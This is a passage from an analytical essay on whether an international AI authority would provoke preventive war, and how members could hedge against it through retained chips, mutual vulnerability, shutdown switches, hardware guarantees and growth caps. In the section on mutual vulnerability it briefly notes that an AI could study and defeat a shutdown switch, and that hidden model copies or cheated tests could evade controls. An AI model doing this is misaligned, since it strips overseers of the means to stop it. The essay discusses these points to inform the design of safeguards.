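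States outside the authority would have more to fear from it than members would, because they would have no votes or shutdown switches. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

China might be more patient. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. A country following this strategy would want to spy on its rival rather than sabotage it, because sabotage would destroy what it hoped to copy. But an AI authority that kept its models secret and controlled the supply of chips would make this strategy harder. The restrictions that preserved the authority's lead could therefore give a country that would otherwise have waited a reason to attack.

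An outsider that attacked would still face powerful opponents. A missile strike on a Dutch data centre would be an attack on a NATO member, and Japan and South Korea also have defence treaties with the United States. Nuclear weapons would raise the risk for both sides. For most excluded governments, the cost of open war in the model would be closer to 40 than to 2.

Members and outsiders might do better together, with members supplying access and information and outsiders supplying force. But this alliance would have its own commitment problem. If China helped several founders defeat the authority, the founders would have to trust China not to take the captured chips and models for itself. Governments that had joined the authority because they feared China would probably find that hard.

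The timing also differs between the two groups. Members would lose strength when they closed their frontier programmes, probably while they still trusted the authority. An outsider would see its rivals pool their chips and researchers, and might expect the largest shift in power to come soon after the treaty took effect. The risk of attack by an excluded great power could therefore be highest at the founding, years before the authority had done anything to alarm its own members. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. The same argument applies to an international project that left out a great power.

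### Could the authority reassure them?

Mueller observes that a government compares war with the alternative, so an authority can discourage an attack by making peace more attractive as well as making war more damaging for the attacker. He gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders saw no acceptable future without one. An AI authority could offer states a better future by sharing its benefits, growing more slowly or showing restraint.

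Sharing benefits is the easiest of these to arrange, but the commitment problem limits its effect. In the model's first case, fighting now was worth 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. Suppose the authority instead offers the declining state half of the prize every year. If the state were certain to receive every share, the offer would be worth 5 and it would accept. But suppose the state is certain only of the first year's share, worth 0.5, and believes the authority will keep its word after that with probability q. The offer is then worth 0.5 + 4.5q, and the state accepts only if q is at least 56%.

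Mueller notes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. The project described in "Intelsat for AGI" would meet this standard for countries' behaviour, because it could withdraw benefits from those that broke the rules. Countries could not as easily withdraw anything from the project, so chips installed on a country's own soil would reassure it more than a promise of future profits.

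Membership may reassure some outsiders too. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might calm Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American intentions. This depends on how the project makes decisions, because Chinese officials would take little comfort from allies whom Washington could outvote on most questions. *towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a shared programme under verifiable, multilateral oversight. A government that might otherwise attack such a programme could have people inside it.

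Slower growth more directly addresses the cause Powell identified. Suppose war costs 2 and the state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10% as before, but in equal steps over several years. The condition for attacking then applies to each year's step.

| Time taken to fall from 50% to 10% | Left side in the first year | Right side | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.41 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 2 years | 0.23 | 0.12 | Yes |
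| 4 years | 0.14 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 8 years | 0.095 | 0.12 | No |

Over eight years, the authority can always offer the state enough to make waiting another year worthwhile. The state never attacks, and it still ends up with a 10% chance of winning. Slower growth can therefore prevent a war without preserving the balance of power. It helps a counter-coalition only if its members use the extra years to strengthen themselves or bargain for lasting safeguards. The payments that keep them peaceful may also make them less inclined to do either.

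An authority might also find it hard to prove that it was going slowly, because other states couldn't tell how fast its research was advancing by counting its chips. And it would have to trust that no secret competitor was catching up, though a monopoly on advanced chips would reduce that risk.

Restraint is the hardest to interpret. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate others. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough on their own. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments usually notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

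An authority that planned to dominate others would also have good reason to behave well until its lead was decisive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the authority is trustworthy. If a trustworthy authority would act with restraint 95% of the time and a patient aggressor would do so 90% of the time, seeing restraint raises the government's confidence only to 71%. Suppose instead that the authority lets outsiders test its unreleased models, which a trustworthy authority would do 60% of the time and an aggressor 10% of the time. The government's confidence then rises from 70% to 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show why restraint reassures others only if an aggressor would find it hard to imitate.

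Delaney mentions one such step, which no earlier power could have taken. The leading state could give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. If this worked, the promise would no longer depend on the goodwill of future leaders. But foreign governments would need to verify that the AI had the rule, that training had made the AI follow it, and that nobody had kept a second version without it. Methods for aligning AI are still imperfect, so an adversary would have little reason to stake its survival on the AI following the rule. Delaney also doubts that the United States would be willing to constrain itself this much.

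## How much would retained capacity and mutual vulnerability protect?

States that doubt the authority's promises could protect themselves in two ways. They could retain national capacity by keeping chips, expertise and forces outside its control. Or they could ensure mutual vulnerability, in which the authority and its members can each do the other unacceptable harm. The strategic balance of 1946 would have combined the two, but they work differently and either can fail without the other.

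### What a state could keep

The cheapest capacity for a state to retain is the ability to run existing models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a government and its critical infrastructure. It recommends storing the model weights domestically, and the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why. An American order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from Americans, so it suspended the model, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

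A country that has stored a model's files also needs the hardware to run them. For example, Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The stored model stays the same while the authority's models improve.

Training new models is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's leading model fairly cheaply. But the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Members of "Intelsat for AGI" would also have to stay below the treaty's training limit.

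Almost no state could make its own advanced chips. Huawei has tried harder than anyone outside the established supply chain, and Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips are improving more slowly than Nvidia's. On paper, the gap between the two companies' best chips will grow from about sevenfold to more than seventeenfold next year.

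Most states' retained capacity would run on imported chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A coalition against an American-led authority would therefore depend on American companies for spare parts and replacements.

### Could middle powers pool enough?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the most detailed case for pooling. It argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models. These countries have good researchers and some computing power, but too little to stay at the frontier alone.

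Other countries would start far behind the United States in computing capacity. The blueprint puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% as many.

Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together, the five would have roughly as many chips as Colossus 2, which according to Woodward and Rogoyski already has about 550,000.

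The blueprint projects these costs for the leading developer:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford these costs. But a developer may need several training runs and clusters a year, and the projections only extend past growth. The blueprint also cites much higher forecasts, including one that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership would not have to match American spending, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

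Their best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar and counted everyone who works in or comes from any other country. A French researcher who had spent 20 years at a Californian company would count. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many of them the partnership might recruit than an estimate of how many it would.

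The blueprint also assumes that bridge powers can keep buying advanced chips, mostly from American companies. It covers the computing power needed to train models but not what is needed to serve them to users, and it says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. An AI authority could cut off the chips, and its treaty would ban the training. So the blueprint is better evidence of what these countries could build before joining an authority than of what they could rebuild after turning against it.

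European countries have agreed to set up a joint frontier laboratory with more than €1 billion of initial funding, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The initial funding is well under half the blueprint's projected cost of a single leading training run that year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of world AI compute in 2031 under present policies. A much more ambitious effort might raise that share to 15%, but most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, and some would belong to American companies.

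### How long catching up would take

Suppose a coalition has 10% of the authority's computing capacity and doubles it every six months, while the authority doubles its own every year. The coalition then gains one doubling a year on the authority. It needs log₂10, or 3.3, doublings to draw level, so it reaches parity in about 3.3 years. In general,

years to parity = log₂(1/r) / (c − a)

where *r* is the coalition's starting capacity as a share of the authority's, and *c* and *a* are the number of times a year that the coalition and the authority double. The table assumes that the coalition always doubles every six months.

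| Coalition's starting capacity | Authority doubles every year | Every nine months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 5 years | Never |
| 25% | 2 years | 3 years | Never |
| 50% | 1 year | 1.5 years | Never |

The nine-month column is the closest to current conditions, because Epoch AI finds that new global AI computing capacity doubles about that often. An authority that already owned most of the world's chips could not grow much faster than chip production. A small coalition could, but only by taking an ever larger share of new chips. In the 3.3-year case, if the authority starts with 100 units of capacity and the coalition with 10, both end with 1,000. The coalition needs 23% of all new chips in the first year and 60% in the last 12 months. The authority would have plenty of time to notice the coalition's growing share and press chipmakers to stop supplying it.

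Faster improvement in the authority's software could also cancel out the coalition's progress. Suppose the authority's software becomes three times as efficient each year, as the Multi-Sovereign proposal estimates, and the coalition's becomes only twice as efficient. The authority's effective capacity then grows sixfold a year and the coalition's eightfold, so parity takes eight years. If the coalition's software improves by only 50% a year, both sides' capacity grows sixfold a year and the coalition never catches up.

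A coalition that only wanted to avoid defeat might not need parity. If it could hold out with a third of the authority's capacity, it would reach that level from a starting point of 10% in 1.7 years in the original case. If its capacity did not grow for a year while its members negotiated, it would fall to 5% of the authority's, and reaching parity would take 5.3 years, including the delay, instead of 3.3.

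### Withstanding an attack without parity

A state might not need to catch up if it could survive whatever the authority did to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends something similar to the United States in its competition with other great powers. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes. The idea comes from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

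Mazarr makes a fuller case for a related strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium". He proposes dispersing and hardening AI facilities, greatly improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to recover from disasters and keep functioning when systems are damaged. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, and he wants attacks using AI to be equally unrewarding.

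Resilience should appeal to a coalition because much of it is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted cyberattacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a country short of money would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing these weaknesses than by training a model. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need the best AI.

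But defenders cannot rely on old models indefinitely, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

Both RAND proposals are also written for a country with its own frontier AI. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, but members of an AI authority would have agreed to fall behind. Resilience would not stop the authority from outgrowing its members or charging them more for its services. A country that could restore its electricity within a day of a cyberattack might still have to accept the authority's terms for new medicines.

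### What makes mutual vulnerability last

Under mutual vulnerability, the weaker side only has to be able to hurt the authority, not match it. The members' main threat would be to shut down the authority's data centres, and the authority's would be to withdraw its services. This standoff would last only if several conditions held.

Each side has to be able to carry out its threat alone. A member that needs five others to agree has a weaker threat than one that can act without them, because the authority can bribe or frighten the others.

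The state also has to be able to act before the authority can move its work elsewhere. Other governments should be able to see what the state has done and why, so that they do not mistake a shutdown for an accident or the start of a war.

A shutdown must threaten enough harm to deter the authority, but the member ordering it must be able to survive it. Suppose domination by the authority would cause a member 50 units of harm, and a shutdown has a 40% chance of preventing it. The shutdown would then avert 20 units of harm on average, so the member will order it only if the shutdown itself would cause the member less than 20. A country that could run its own older models in the meantime might suffer 10, which would make its threat credible. If its hospitals and tax offices could not work without the authority, it might suffer 30, and the authority could safely ignore the threat. Even modest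 retained capacity can therefore make mutual vulnerability much more secure.

Finally, mutual vulnerability protects only if neither side can secretly remove the threat. Missile submarines meet this condition fairly well, but a shutdown switch does not, because it sits inside the authority's data centres, where the authority's AI could study it for years. The authority could also hide a copy of its models somewhere without a switch. Members would therefore need more than one way to stop the machines, and regular tests that actually stopped them.

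### Building the balance into the chips

The tamper-proof chips that Petrie and colleagues propose might help maintain such a balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists seven ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead. Some would not need special chips, and all have weaknesses.

| Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cap the size of models, the data or the compute used in training | Better algorithms get more from the same inputs |
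| Cap the total compute in data centres | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
| Cap what AI systems are able to do | Needs tests that a developer cannot cheat, and the side with more chips can still use its AI more widely |
| Share the leading models | Hard to enforce automatically without a trusted third party |
| Give each bloc a veto over the others' compute or large training runs | A veto limited to new training runs is hard to build, and a general one can shut down harmless work too |
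| Put all frontier development in one shared project | Governments would have to give up their own programmes |
| Limit the size of armed forces | Cyberattacks, persuasion and better strategy may need no new weapons |

The shared project is the AI authority itself, so its members would have to look for protection among the other six. Sharing models could give them more protection than they would get under "Intelsat for AGI". Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leader could install a model on another state's chips so that the state could use it privately and the leader could never withdraw it. The state could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would remove the fear of a sudden cutoff, although the authority could still refuse to supply the next model.

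Aarne and Petrie also tested whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement to restrain their AI. Both might keep it if each valued winning the race only about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, cheating first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified calculation shows how this could change with an AI authority. Count the existing balance as 1, victory as 1.5, defeat as 0 and catastrophe as −1. Breaking the agreement is then worth

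0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.91

which is less than 1, so a rational bloc keeps its word. But if the side that cheats is already so far ahead that it has a 95% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.18. The agreement is stable between near-equals and unstable once one side has a large lead, so it cannot be the only thing preventing that lead.

Chips that automatically refuse forbidden work create another danger. If one party secretly found a way around the rules, the others would still be bound by them, and the cheater might be able to veto the update that fixed the flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they had done, because the other parties could stop complying as soon as they detected cheating. The danger would be greater with an AI authority, which would have the best AI for finding flaws.

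Inspectors would also struggle to guarantee that no chip had been altered. If they examined one finished chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. That risk of detection could deter a government from evading a cap on training, since training takes many chips. But stealing a model might take only one altered chip, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

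None of this hardware is ready, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the technology might take several years to develop. It also points out that an AI system with no obviously threatening abilities could still contribute to general research whose results could help its owner overpower others. The balance of power could therefore shift even if a cap on dangerous capabilities held.

### What the hedges would cost

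Chips that protect a state from the authority can also be used to train a rival AI, which would take away the freedom to slow down that MacAskill wants a monopoly to provide. Suppose the authority pauses its expansion to study an alarming new model, while a coalition with 10% of its capacity keeps doubling every six months. The coalition would catch up in 20 months, so the authority would have to resume before then or lose its lead. National chip reserves also become more dangerous as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a stock of chips can do after two years what would have taken nine times as many chips at the start.

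A shutdown that many governments can order is open to abuse. Suppose each of nine founders has a 2% chance a year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as extracting money. The table compares a rule that lets any one founder order a shutdown with a rule that requires at least two, assuming the founders decide independently.

| | One founder is enough | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | 17% | 1.3% |
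| Chance of a shutdown after real abuse, if each founder is 50% likely to act | 99.8% | 98% |
| The same, if each is only 10% likely to act | 61% | 23% |

Requiring a second founder to agree to a shutdown prevents most needless shutdowns. This weakens the protection only slightly if the founders are reasonably brave, but removes much of it if they are timid or the authority has divided them. A compromise would let any founder order a pause of a few days and require others to agree before extending it.

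Governments that can disrupt each other might also do so when nobody has done anything wrong. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In its simplest version, the two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Founders who expected to deal with one another for decades would have more reason to hold back than players in a game played once.

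Both hedges also weaken over time. If members restore their reserve to 20% of the authority's capacity every three years, while that capacity doubles every year, the reserve falls to 2.5% just before each renewal. Switches and cyber defences similarly become outdated, and members may not notice until they need them. A parliament may be reluctant to keep paying for chips whose main purpose is to guard against a partner that has so far behaved well.

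### Capping the authority instead

Members could avoid some of these costs by limiting the authority's growth instead of enlarging their own reserves. Suppose they have a fixed reserve equal to 10% of the authority's capacity, and that capacity doubles every year. They can either triple the reserve or slow the doubling to once every two years.

| Years later | Reserve if members triple it | Reserve if they slow the authority |
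|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The larger reserve protects members better than the cap for about three years, after which the cap protects them better. The cap also puts no more chips under national control, so it does less to restart a race. Members who expected the danger to come soon after the founding might still prefer the reserve.

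A limit on chips alone would not be enough, because the authority's software would keep improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes controls for governments that want to restrain one another, taken from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. These controls would also restrict any research that makes a limit on training compute less effective. Members of an AI authority would have to apply the same controls to the authority itself, using inspectors who did not work for it.

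Members would also have to accept slower progress in medicine and other fields, and trust that no outsider or secret project would overtake the authority while the cap was in place. If China stayed outside and kept building, members might decide to lift the cap just as the authority was becoming hard to control.

The leading state would probably resist a cap. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a "sovereignty guarantee", which would let it keep advancing if it promised not to threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. "Intelsat for AGI" makes this kind of promise to countries in good standing. But nobody can list in advance every technology that such a promise would need to cover, and by the time a new one appeared, the weaker states would be too far behind to object effectively. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that lagging states may prefer to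 press for a balance of power early, while they still have economic and military leverage. The smaller founders of an AI authority would have the most leverage before they closed their own frontier programmes.
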